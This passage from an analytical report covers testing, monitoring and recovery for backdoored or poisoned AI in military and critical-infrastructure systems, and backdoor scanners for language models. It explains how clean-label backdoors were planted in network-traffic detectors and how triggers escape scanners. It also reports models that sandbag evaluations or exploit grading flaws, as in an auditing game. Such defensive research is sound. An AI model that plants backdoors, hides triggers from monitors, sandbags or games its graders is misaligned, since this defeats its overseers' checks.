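A team can reach that target without doing any more damage. Suppose θ_P is 0.5 and the other two weights are 0.25, and the baseline attack slows the vehicle to 60 percent of its usual speed, with T and C both at 0.8. The weighted sum is 0.7 and the score is 1.43. If the team later halves the time and the cost, the sum falls to 0.5 and the score rises by 40 percent to 2.0, although the vehicle is no slower than before. A commander should therefore ask for P separately, even though cheap, quick attacks do matter in war. Bastian's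 slides also call the inverse of the score a proxy for operational risk, but a low value means high risk, because the attack is cheap, quick and damaging.

SABER started later than planned. DARPA told bidders to expect a November 2025 start. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported BAE's $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May. HigherGov (2026), a contracts database, dates BAE's work from February 2026 to January 2028. If the 24 months began with that contract, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from about June 2026 to February 2027.

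As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results. Detailed results may never become public, because much of the work is classified and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. SABER also excludes language models and does not develop defences, although the red team will tell the systems' owners what it finds.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Ordinary operational tests measure how often a system fails in realistic conditions. Suppose the ground vehicle completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

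(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that is about 1 failure in 1,000. A vehicle that failed more often than that would have had at least a 95 percent chance of failing at least once during the test. The true rate may be much lower, but lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

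The trials also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but these all show the same stretch of road and amount to little more than one trial. A test team that ran 20 separate drives a day for a week would have 140 trials, and even with no failures, the bound would only fall to about 2 percent.

None of this helps with a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the tests. Let q be the share of encounters that contain the trigger, a the attack success rate, and e the failure rate when the trigger is absent. The overall failure rate is then:

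(1 − q) · e + q · a

On the test range q is zero, so a drops out of the formula and the 3,000 clean trials bound only e. In battle the enemy chooses q. If a is 95 percent and the enemy paints the marking on every tank, q is 1 and the vehicle will miss about 95 percent of them, even though a properly conducted test bounded e at 1 in 1,000.

Testing a suspected marking would take few trials, since a backdoor that works 95 percent of the time would go undetected in two trials only once in 400. The difficulty is the number of possible markings. Twenty shapes in ten colours, ten sizes and fifteen positions make 30,000 markings, or 60,000 trials at two each, and that still omits formations of vehicles and combinations of two triggers. The National Academies committee called testing against all possible triggers "intractable". For backdoors that degrade performance, it recommended that testers simulate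 such an attack and check that the system's monitor detects it. This is a practical way to test the monitor, but an attacker's backdoor may be subtler than the simulated one.

The 3/n rule does not apply to a red team's failed attacks either, because they are not a random sample of what an enemy might try. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failures shows only that this team did not find one with the skills, tools and access it had.

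### How findings reach a commander

After testers report their findings, officials decide whether to fix each weakness, restrict how units use the system, or accept the remaining risk. For major US weapons programmes, the law requires the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), to report before full-rate production on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

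Red team findings can lose much of their detail before they reach the unit. A red team may write ten pages on how it got into the retraining database, and the commander may receive only the words "medium cyber risk". To use the finding, the commander needs to know which version of the model the team attacked, what access the team had, which weaknesses are still open, and who accepted them.

An assurance case keeps this information together in a structured argument. It breaks a broad claim, such as "this vehicle is fit for this patrol", into narrower claims, and links each one to its evidence and the assumptions that evidence depends on. Engineers have long used safety cases, which have the same structure, for aircraft and nuclear plants. Part of a case for the ground vehicle might look like this.

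| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle loaded the approved model | Attestation report from this morning | The enemy has not extracted the vehicle's key, and nobody has altered the model in memory since |
| It misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary targets | 3,000 independent trials without a miss | The patrol area resembles the test range, and the model has not changed since the trials |
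| Outsiders cannot alter the retraining data | A red team failed to get in, and auditors checked the access logs | The enemy is no more capable than the red team and has no insider |
| The model has no backdoor | Signed data records and a clean scan | The data was sound when signed, and the scanner can detect the kind of backdoor an attacker would use |

The last column is the most useful one in the field, because a commander is often the first to know that an assumption no longer holds. If the vehicle went missing overnight, the first claim in the report is no longer supported. The table also shows that the fourth claim is much weaker than the first. An honest author would reword it as "our checks found no backdoor".

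Assurance cases can become paperwork to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they already assumed the Nimrod was safe. Someone with no stake in the outcome should therefore try to refute an assurance case's argument, much as a red team tries to break the system.

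### Which rules require evidence about tampering

The Pentagon set out its rules for operational tests of AI in Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024 (DoD, 2024). Every programme must have a data plan that documents the "pedigree" and history of the training data. Testers must also have an independent set of test data that the developers never see, which makes it harder for a supplier to tune a model to the test. They must consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for its final hardware.

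The manual is less strict about attacks, listing performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks" among the things that tests of the model "may include". A programme could therefore document where its data came from without testing whether anyone had poisoned it.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, so it does not cover the intelligence officer's assistant. General cyber rules still apply. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports on a new manual that covers cyber testing of all the department's systems during development.

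The Army has been building a guide called the AI Layered Defense Framework. Swanson (2024), in *The Calculus of Caution*, describes it as a toolkit that programme managers can use to assess their own systems for AI-specific risks and choose suitable protections. Every system would get basic protections. Software of strategic value to a smaller group of users would get more, and models that must not be compromised would get the strongest available. Swanson names data poisoning as a risk and says the acquisition office wants ways to detect "Trojaned" data and backdoors before deployment.

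Matching protection to importance is sensible, since no force has the resources to examine office tools as closely as targeting systems. But letting programmes assess their own systems is a weakness, because a manager with a deadline has a reason to put a system in a lower layer. An attacker may also prefer a lightly protected tool that feeds information to a heavily protected one.

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to all defence projects that include AI, so it covers language models, where the US manual has a gap. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists protection against adversarial threats, AI risks in safety cases, and assurance from suppliers that covers the provenance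 of their data. But the ministry's covering note describes the policy as an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply are expected to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

| Policy | Systems covered | Evidence about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| US Manual 5000.101 | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, except generative AI and reinforcement learning | Requires the history of the training data; lists adversarial attacks as an optional part of model tests |
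| Army AI Layered Defense Framework, as described in 2024 | All Army AI, in three layers | Helps managers assess poisoning and other risks; an aid to self-assessment, not a standard of proof |
| UK JSP 936 | All defence projects that include AI | Expects suppliers to give assurance about data provenance and teams to address adversarial threats; allows gradual compliance |

All three focus more on where data came from than on whether a finished model contains a backdoor. This may be realistic, since TrojAI found the scanners unreliable on unfamiliar models, but a commander should not take compliance with any of the three as evidence that someone has looked for a backdoor.

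The US rules also depend on DOT&E, an office that has lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows authorised civilian posts falling from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovering to 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 100 lost posts, which doesn't match GAO's table. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining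 staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

DOT&E also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173 in 2025. A 2023 directive made the office responsible for judging whether autonomous weapons under its oversight had passed rigorous tests in realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action". An autonomous weapon that leaves the list loses this independent check, and GAO's totals don't show how many of the 92 programmes removed were autonomous weapons. The office's cyber assessment programme has fared better than the rest, with nine of its ten posts restored by January 2026. DARPA names DOT&E as an intended user of SABER's methods, so this small staff may also have to turn them into routine tests.

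## Monitoring, fallback and recovery in military units and critical infrastructure

Testers can judge only the version they have, in conditions they have thought of. Once a system is in service, its users have to notice when something goes wrong, and they need a way to carry on without it.

### What operators can watch

An operator can check each input for signs of manipulation before trusting the answer. Reese and colleagues describe a method from Boston University that runs a model on the same picture several times with some of its neurons randomly switched off. This usually lowers the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence should fall less if a trigger is forcing the answer, so an unusually small drop is suspicious. For the intelligence officer's AI assistant, a simpler filter could flag documents that contain invisible characters.

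Input checks may catch pasted patches, printed patterns and crude hidden instructions, but they tend to miss triggers that look ordinary, such as vehicles driving in a certain formation. They also don't help if someone has swapped or sabotaged the model, because the inputs are then normal.

These checks also need good examples of normal inputs. In one experiment with SRI International's correcting filter, triggers still worked 18 percent of the time when the 300 reference pictures came from the right setting, and 29 percent of the time when they came from elsewhere. Slipping five poisoned pictures into the 300 raised the rate from 18 to 26 percent. A unit that moves from the desert to a city may have to collect new reference pictures, and it should guard them as carefully as the model.

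Comparing the drone's detector with one from another supplier can expose a backdoor, because the second model is unlikely to respond to the same trigger. But ordinary errors also cause many disagreements. Suppose the drone passes 2,000 vehicles a day and each detector independently misses 5 percent of them. The two will disagree about roughly 190 vehicles a day, typically varying by about 13. If a backdoor hides ten tanks, the total rises to just under 200, which is too small a change to stand out from the usual variation. An analyst who looked at the disputed pictures might still notice the backdoor, because ten of them would show tanks with the same marking. The comparison misses anything that fools both detectors, such as a good decoy or a backdoor in a base network that both suppliers used.

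The unit can also record how a system behaves when it is new and watch for drift from that baseline. For the drone, the record might include the number of detections per hour and the spread of confidence scores. If someone edits the settings file so that the screen shows only very confident detections, the hourly number will fall at once. An attack that changes the system's behavior gradually is harder to detect, especially if the monitoring software keeps updating the baseline, so the unit should also keep the original record. Monitoring for drift won't reveal a dormant backdoor, and a change in the weather may set off false alarms.

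A known-answer test runs a model on inputs for which the unit already has the right results. Before each flight, a drone crew could run 300 stored pictures through the detector and compare its output with the approved version's. On the same hardware the two should match almost exactly, so the test can reveal a swapped model or corrupted memory even if accuracy has barely changed. Using 300 pictures gives about a 95 percent chance of revealing a change that affects one picture in a hundred. The test complements attestation, which shows what a machine has loaded but not how the model behaves.

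The stored pictures should enter the system where the camera's pictures do, and the crew should read the results from the operator's screen. Otherwise the test skips the settings and software in between. The test can't reveal a backdoor unless one of the pictures contains the trigger, and an intruder who has seen the pictures can make an altered model pass. For an assistant whose answers vary between runs, the comparison has to be looser.

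Operators can also monitor what a model does, such as the commands it issues, for actions that nobody requested. But a rare trigger that looks ordinary could get past all of these checks, so designers should assume that a backdoor will sometimes activate.

### Limiting the damage

An assistant that summarises reports doesn't need to send messages or edit the database it reads. If it can't do either, a hidden instruction in a captured document may spoil a summary but can't leak files or plant false records. The surrounding software has to enforce these limits, because an attacker who hijacks the model can override an instruction not to send messages.

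A separate safety mechanism can prevent some kinds of harm whatever the AI does. On the ground vehicle, for example, a simple laser sensor could apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is too close. It should not share a computer or data with the AI, because one intrusion could then defeat both. Engineers can check such a mechanism thoroughly because it follows a fixed rule. But they cannot write a simple rule to check whether the vehicle has identified the right target.

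That judgement often falls to a person, whose approval may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. An officer who sees only a picture with the AI's label on it has little basis for disagreeing. A second source helps if there is time to consult it. Maven reportedly helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes, although many people presumably shared the work. The officer also reviews only what the AI proposes and won't be shown a tank that a backdoor makes the detector skip, so someone should regularly check footage in which the detector found nothing.

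The unit also needs a tested way to work without the AI. Suppose an intelligence cell handles 300 reports a day with the assistant and 60 without it. Its plan should specify which 60 to handle first and where analysts can find the original documents. A plan that worked when the assistant was introduced may fail two years later if nobody has written a summary by hand since.

### Critical infrastructure

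An air force can ground a suspect drone, but a power company can't stop supplying electricity while it investigates a suspect model. However, the company can check the model against physical measurements, and its engineers have long experience with automatic protection.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, gives advice for companies that run critical infrastructure. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as opening the valves in a water plant. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, publicised the guidance the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

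The strongest warning in the guidance from CISA and its partners is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The guidance also advises caution about letting any AI control equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where an AI does have such control, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or other sensors to bring in a person.

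They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the control network. An intruder who takes over the AI has no ready route to the pumps or circuit breakers. They also want staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses.

Companies should be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and they should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before they do so. The agencies warn that workers who rely on AI may lose the skills needed for manual control. They advise companies to negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off, and to expect vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice.

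All of this guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing legal duties, so a power, water or nuclear operator must still satisfy its own regulator. The agencies caution that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards these sectors require, and that international AI standards are mostly designed for ordinary IT. They tell companies to include data poisoning in their threat models but give little detail on how to recognise a backdoor.

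### Example: a load forecaster

Suppose a grid operator uses an AI model to forecast the next day's peak demand, which is around 10,000 megawatts. The forecast's error has a standard deviation of 200 megawatts. If the forecast is much too low, too few power plants will be ready.

The operator learns the true demand a day later, so it can measure the error of every forecast. Suppose an intruder makes each one 100 megawatts too low. On any single day, the error looks ordinary. If daily errors are unrelated, the average error over n days has a standard deviation of 200/√n, so the bias reaches three standard deviations when:

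100 = 3 × 200/√n

n = 36

The operator would therefore need about five weeks of forecasts to be fairly sure that something was wrong.

A backdoor might instead wait for the coldest evening of the year and make the forecast 1,200 megawatts too low. Finding out a day later would be no use. But the operator can compare each forecast beforehand with a simple formula based on temperature and the day of the week. If the formula's error has a standard deviation of 400 megawatts and is unrelated to the AI's, the gap between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of:

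√(200² + 400²) ≈ 447 megawatts

An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound only when the AI's forecast was at least 1,340 megawatts below the formula's, so it would probably miss the attack. An alarm set at 900 megawatts would catch it about three times in four, but would also raise about eight false alarms a year. The operator can afford these, because each one only requires paying for some extra plants to stand by for an evening.

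The grid also has protection that doesn't use the forecast. If demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency falls too far, automatic relays limit the harm by cutting some customers' power to prevent a wider collapse.

### Backdoored malware and network-traffic detectors

The grid operator's intrusion detector is harder to monitor than its forecaster because the operator can check forecasts against outcomes the next day but has no similar record of the attacks the detector missed. TrojAI built backdoored models of this kind to test whether scanners could find them.

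The models in the network-traffic round of February 2024 examined the first 784 bytes of a network session, arranged as a 28-by-28 picture with one byte per pixel. They had to classify each session as either ordinary traffic, from programs such as Gmail and Skype, or a botnet's communications with computers it had taken over. To plant a backdoor, the testers identified the bytes that most influenced a model's decisions. They then set some of those bytes to chosen values in a portion of the harmless training examples, changing only the packets' contents so that the packets stayed valid.

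The testers did not change any labels, and the altered examples were harmless, so an auditor who checked every label would have found no mistakes. But the model learned to treat the chosen bytes as a sign of harmless traffic, so an attacker could add them to malicious traffic to get it through.

The table gives the highest scores that Reese and colleagues list for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

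| Models | Trigger | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors | Chosen values for 3 to 30 of the 135 features measured in each file | 0.99 |
| Android malware detectors | Changes to the permissions and hardware that an app requests | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detectors, February 2024 | Chosen bytes in the packets' contents | 0.72 |

Some backdoors in malware detectors may be harder to find than the two scores of 0.99 suggest. While preparing the Android round, the testers tried an existing detection method that scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. The scores also apply to scanning a model before use, so they don't show whether a monitor would catch triggered traffic in service. Reese and colleagues report results for filtering inputs, but only for images.

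In March 2024 the testers repeated the network-traffic round with randomised hardware and internet addresses, so that models could not rely on recognising particular machines. Balakrishnan and Lakkur note in *TrojAI Alternate Analysis* that the teams struggled with this version. Memorisation is also an ordinary flaw that a grid operator should check for, because a detector that has memorised a botnet's addresses may do well in a test on similar data but miss the same botnet when it uses new ones.

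The grid operator could replay recorded attacks every week as a known-answer test. This would show whether someone had swapped or degraded the detector, but the recordings wouldn't contain an attacker's trigger. A better complement is a fixed list of which control computers may communicate with each other, which is practical because their traffic is usually regular. Adding a trigger to a packet doesn't change its destination, so the list would still block a connection to an unapproved address. It wouldn't stop an intruder who had already taken over an approved computer.

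### Recovering from a compromise

When an alarm looks serious, the unit or company should first stop people and machines from acting on the system's output, then disconnect the system from its networks. It should leave the computer switched on if that is safe, because an attacker may have changed the model only in memory, and a restart would then reload the clean file and erase the evidence.

Investigators need copies of everything that was running, including the model, its settings and standing instructions, and the contents of memory. They should hash the copies immediately. If they suspect a backdoor, recent inputs are especially valuable because the trigger is probably among them. A drone that records over its video every few hours may erase that evidence before anyone looks.

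A compromised model can be replaced with an earlier version, but the one just before it may be compromised too. If a labelling firm planted a backdoor in March, every version trained on its pictures since then is suspect, and the depot has to go back to February's. A good bill of materials shows which versions are affected. A vehicle that properly rejects outdated models will also reject February's, so the depot has to sign that model again under a new version number. Investigators also need to close the route the attacker used, or the attacker can use it again.

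The unit must next decide which past decisions to re-examine. The suspect period starts when the unit last had good evidence that the system was sound, and it may cover thousands of decisions. If the unit kept the inputs, it can run them through a clean model and have people review the cases where the new answers differ from the originals. This is one reason to follow CISA's advice to log an AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity that distinguishes it from human users and other machines. Reviewers should start with decisions that they can still change, such as entries on a current target list.

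A compromised system's past output matters more in some cases than in others. A grid operator's load forecasts from last month can do little harm now, unless someone has used them to train another model. A backdoored intrusion detector is more serious, because an intruder it missed last month may still be in the network. The operator would have to search the whole network as well as replace the detector.

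### Exercises

The 18th Communications Squadron at Kadena Air Base in Japan rehearsed for a compromised AI model on October 20–24, 2025. Berry's *Ghost in the model* reports that the squadron developed countermeasures for four simulated scenarios, working from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The squadron explored threats including poisoned training data that makes an AI system mistake friendly systems for hostile ones, and commands hidden in legitimate datasets.

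Berry's article calls the event a case study and gives no results, so it shows that a unit has prepared for this kind of attack but not how well the unit would cope. A more demanding exercise would secretly alter a tool the unit uses, then measure how long people took to notice and how many bad outputs they acted on before then.

Military units already practise working through equipment failures. In March 2026, weather forecasters at Kadena Air Base kept producing real forecasts while dealing with simulated equipment failures (DVIDS, *BM26 18th OSS weather flight keeps forecasts flowing during exercise*, 2026). Exercise planners could add the loss of an AI tool to such drills with little extra effort.

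### False alarms in combat

If a force checks 200 vehicles every hour with a test that wrongly raises an alarm 1 percent of the time, it will get about 48 false alarms a day. As with scanners, most alarms will be false if real compromises are rare. CISA warns that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns. In combat, a false alarm can lead to deaths by taking a working tool out of use.

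Whether to withdraw a tool depends on what the unit stands to lose either way. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the extra harm from using a compromised tool instead of the fallback, and B the benefit of using a sound tool instead of the fallback. Withdrawing the tool is better when:

p · H > (1 − p) · B

p > B / (B + H)

If H is nine times B, the unit should withdraw the tool whenever the alarm has more than a 10 percent chance of being real. If soldiers under fire depend on the tool to see approaching vehicles, B might be as large as H, and the threshold would rise to 50 percent. Nobody in the field can measure B or H precisely, but the formula shows another advantage of a good fallback, which is that it makes B smaller and so justifies withdrawing the tool on weaker evidence.

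A commander can also restrict a suspect tool without withdrawing it. The unit might keep using the detector to warn of approaching vehicles but stop using it to choose targets, or require a second source for every detection. Commanders should agree on these steps before a mission. They should be wary of any alarm that switches a tool off automatically, because an enemy could trigger the alarm to disable the tool.

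## Whether these methods work on frontier models

TrojAI's final report calls large language models a security crisis that makes traditional detection obsolete, but the largest model in its tests had only 9 billion weights. Reese and colleagues explain that the researchers could not start working on large language models until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and that open-weight reasoning models and AI agents arrived after the programme ended. The report's conclusion about frontier models is therefore largely a prediction, which newer studies can partly test.

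A frontier model is harder to check than the drone's detector. It is far larger, and it answers in free text, so an inspector can't work through a short list of labels. A trigger may be an idea or situation that people could describe in thousands of ways. The model may also use tools and keep notes. The vendor replaces it often, and most customers never see its weights.

| Method | What carries over | What weakens or fails | Who can use it |
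|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Hashes, signatures and records of sources | Judging the content of trillions of words | The vendor |
| Signing | Nearly everything | Test results go out of date with each new version | Anyone who has the file |
| Trigger search | Finding fixed phrases, at least in small models | Finding triggers that are ideas, tasks or situations | Mostly people with the weights |
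| Repair | Going back to an earlier copy | Removing a backdoor with certainty | The vendor, or the owner of an open-weight model |
| Attestation | Confirming which model a machine has loaded | More machines to check | Customers, if the vendor supports it |
| Red team | Attacking the whole system, including its tools | Covering enough of the possible situations | Vendor or customer |
| Monitoring | Logging and limiting what the model does | Judging whether a written answer is slanted | Vendor or customer |

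### Signatures, attestation and data records

Hashing works on frontier models because a hash function treats any model as a string of bits, whatever its size or capabilities. Attestation works too, but a frontier model usually runs on many GPUs, and each machine has to produce proof of what it has loaded. Customers of a hosted model depend on the vendor for both checks, because they have no file to hash and can verify an attestation report only if the vendor provides it along with the approved values.

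A vendor can also hash, sign and log training data at any scale, but judging the content gets harder as the data grows. If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model of any size, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest, an auditor has to find the same small number of documents in a larger dataset.

If a vendor updates its model often, a check that takes weeks may not finish before the model is replaced. Suppose an armed force needs ten weeks to test a model and the vendor releases a new one every eight. A force that always uses the newest version will never use one that it has finished testing. Every version will have a valid signature, but the test results will be for an earlier model. The force could stay on an older version that it has tested, but only while the vendor keeps running it.

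### An approved model can still misbehave

Signatures and attestation can show that a model is the one its maker approved, but not that it behaves as its maker intended. Training can give a model unwanted behaviors without anyone tampering with it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes two: sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, and reward hacking, in which it exploits flaws in how its work is graded.

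If a model learned such behavior during the vendor's own training, its signature would still be valid, and attestation would still confirm that the right version was running.

Deliberate underperformance is hard to notice in ordinary use, because a user who sees one failed task can't tell whether the model held back or found the task difficult. A force could test for it with matched tasks, half presented as military and half as civilian. Suppose the model completed 60 percent of the civilian tasks and 50 percent of the military ones. If the tasks were independent, a tester would need nearly 400 of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The tester would also have to suspect that presenting a task as military affected the model's performance.

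### Microsoft's scanner for language models

The best evidence against TrojAI's pessimistic conclusions is a Microsoft paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
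2. The scanner collects the strings that recur most often, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect. After a real trigger, the model tends to pay little attention to the rest of the prompt, its answer changes, and its next word becomes much easier to predict.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the answers drastically.

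The scanner measures predictability by entropy, which in bits is:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next word. Four equally likely words have an entropy of 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97 percent and lowers the others to 1 percent each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. In one of those five cases, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact one.

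BAIT, the detector that did so well in TrojAI's tests, had a lower detection rate than a rival scanner on every family of models where the researchers could compare the two. BAIT's running time grows with the size of a model's vocabulary, and on the smallest models it did not finish within 24 hours. However, the comparison comes from the rival scanner's makers.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. No alarms in 13 models would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 21 percent, by the same reasoning as for the ground vehicle's clean trials.

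Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a vendor's servers. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the scanner could also train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

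Scanning a much larger model would probably be practical for a vendor, because the scanner runs the model without training it. But tests on models of up to 14 billion weights can't establish whether frontier models memorise poisoned examples as readily as small ones.

### Triggers made of ideas, tasks and conversations

Some backdoors respond to several short strings spread across a conversation, and others switch on when somebody fine-tunes the model, according to earlier work cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A force that fine-tunes a vendor's model on its own reports could activate the second kind, so it should test the model again afterwards.

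Haselhorst and colleagues looked for backdoors triggered by ideas. One of their backdoors slanted a model's answer only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. An intelligence officer might type something uncomfortably similar during routine work.

Their method starts with a public model that the auditor trusts. The auditor trains it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. These prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how far apart their activations are:

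distance = ‖h(suspect) − h(copy)‖

Suppose the activations had only two entries. For a question about baking, the suspect model might give (2.0, 1.0) and the copy (1.9, 1.1), which are 0.14 apart. For a prompt close to the trigger, they might give (5.0, −1.0) and (2.0, 1.0), which are 3.6 apart. The auditor reads the prompts with the largest distances and looks for a common theme.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each suspect model. Most of the models had about 7 billion weights. The team scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The ranking for the policy backdoor scored 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78 and a random order 0.18. When the team trained a model to hide the signal, the backdoor became weaker. Microsoft's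 approach found only weak signs of memorised data in one of the team's backdoors.

These scores may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain some, but an auditor whose collection had none would learn less. The method also only produces a list of material to read, so a person still has to decide what is suspicious.

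Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the auditor already knows what the backdoor does and only wants to find out when it activates. In toy models, their methods could recover triggers that were ideas, but the methods failed in more realistic settings.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoning in which an ordinary task triggers the behaviour. For example, a poisoned model asked for a short verse would usually mention Guatemala. The audit compares the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. It picks the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' next-word probabilities differ most, then collects 90 answers from each model on each of those tasks. It flags the suspect if some word or phrase appears in at least 60 percent of its answers and in none of the base model's.

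The audit correctly reported 56 of 108 poisoned models with 8 billion weights. In about half of the 108, the planted content appeared in fewer than 60 percent of answers, so the attack had not worked well. The audit found 45 of the 53 stronger attacks. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

This audit works without access to the model's weights. Its first stage needs only the five most likely next words at each step, which many vendors' services can supply. However, the audit also needs the base model for comparison, and customers of a frontier vendor often get only the finished assistant. Without the base model, the second stage flagged 28 of the 30 clean models.

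They could compare each new version with the previous one instead, but an update changes the model's behaviour on many tasks at once. When Sun and colleagues spread the harmless training over 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the audit was correct for at most 2 of 12 models, down from 8. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8 but about tripled the work in the second stage.

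### A contest on models with 671 billion weights

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors it had planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, about 48 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. Contestants had the weights and a service that returned answers and activations. They also knew that each copy had a backdoor and could get the unmodified original, so they were in a better position to find a backdoor than most military buyers are.

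*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the contestant tushard, reports that, according to Jane Street, three people found the full trigger for the first model and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The trigger was a grid of Os and dots representing a position in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by simple rules. The model responded by working out the next position.

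*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one contestant found it. Weeks of prompting and studying activations had failed. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the original weights from the altered ones and found changes only in the attention mechanism, which governs how strongly each word influences the others. The contestant then listed the words that matched these changes most closely, many of which contained an O or a dot, and used Google's Gemini model to help work out what they meant.

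Subtraction is powerful if there is a clean original and little else has changed, but a vendor's ordinary update alters far more of a model. If the backdoor entered during the original training, there may be no clean model to subtract.

The contest also produced convincing false alarms. tushard found that the first model checked passwords insecurely when its standing instructions gave the year as 2025, but not when they gave it as 2026 or left out a colon. This looks just like a backdoor, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the contestant zxsimon used an automated search to find strings that made the models repeat certain words endlessly. The same search found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3, which seemed to confirm the result. But the string for the first model had nothing to do with the Game of Life, and zxsimon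 had doubts about it from the start.

These quirks resemble TrojAI's natural trojans. An investigator who found one in a supplier's model would have no official answer to check it against and could easily accuse an innocent supplier.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. Anthropic ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The model's objective was to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers during training. For example, the model had learned that this system favoured recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

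Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Most armed forces have only the fourth team's level of access to the frontier models they use. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of auditing as feasible but labour-intensive.

| Test | Model size (weights) | Found | False alarms | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
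| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed replies | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models | Weights |
| Sun and colleagues, main test | 8 billion | 56 of 108 models | 1 of 30 clean models | Answers and word probabilities from the suspect and its base model |
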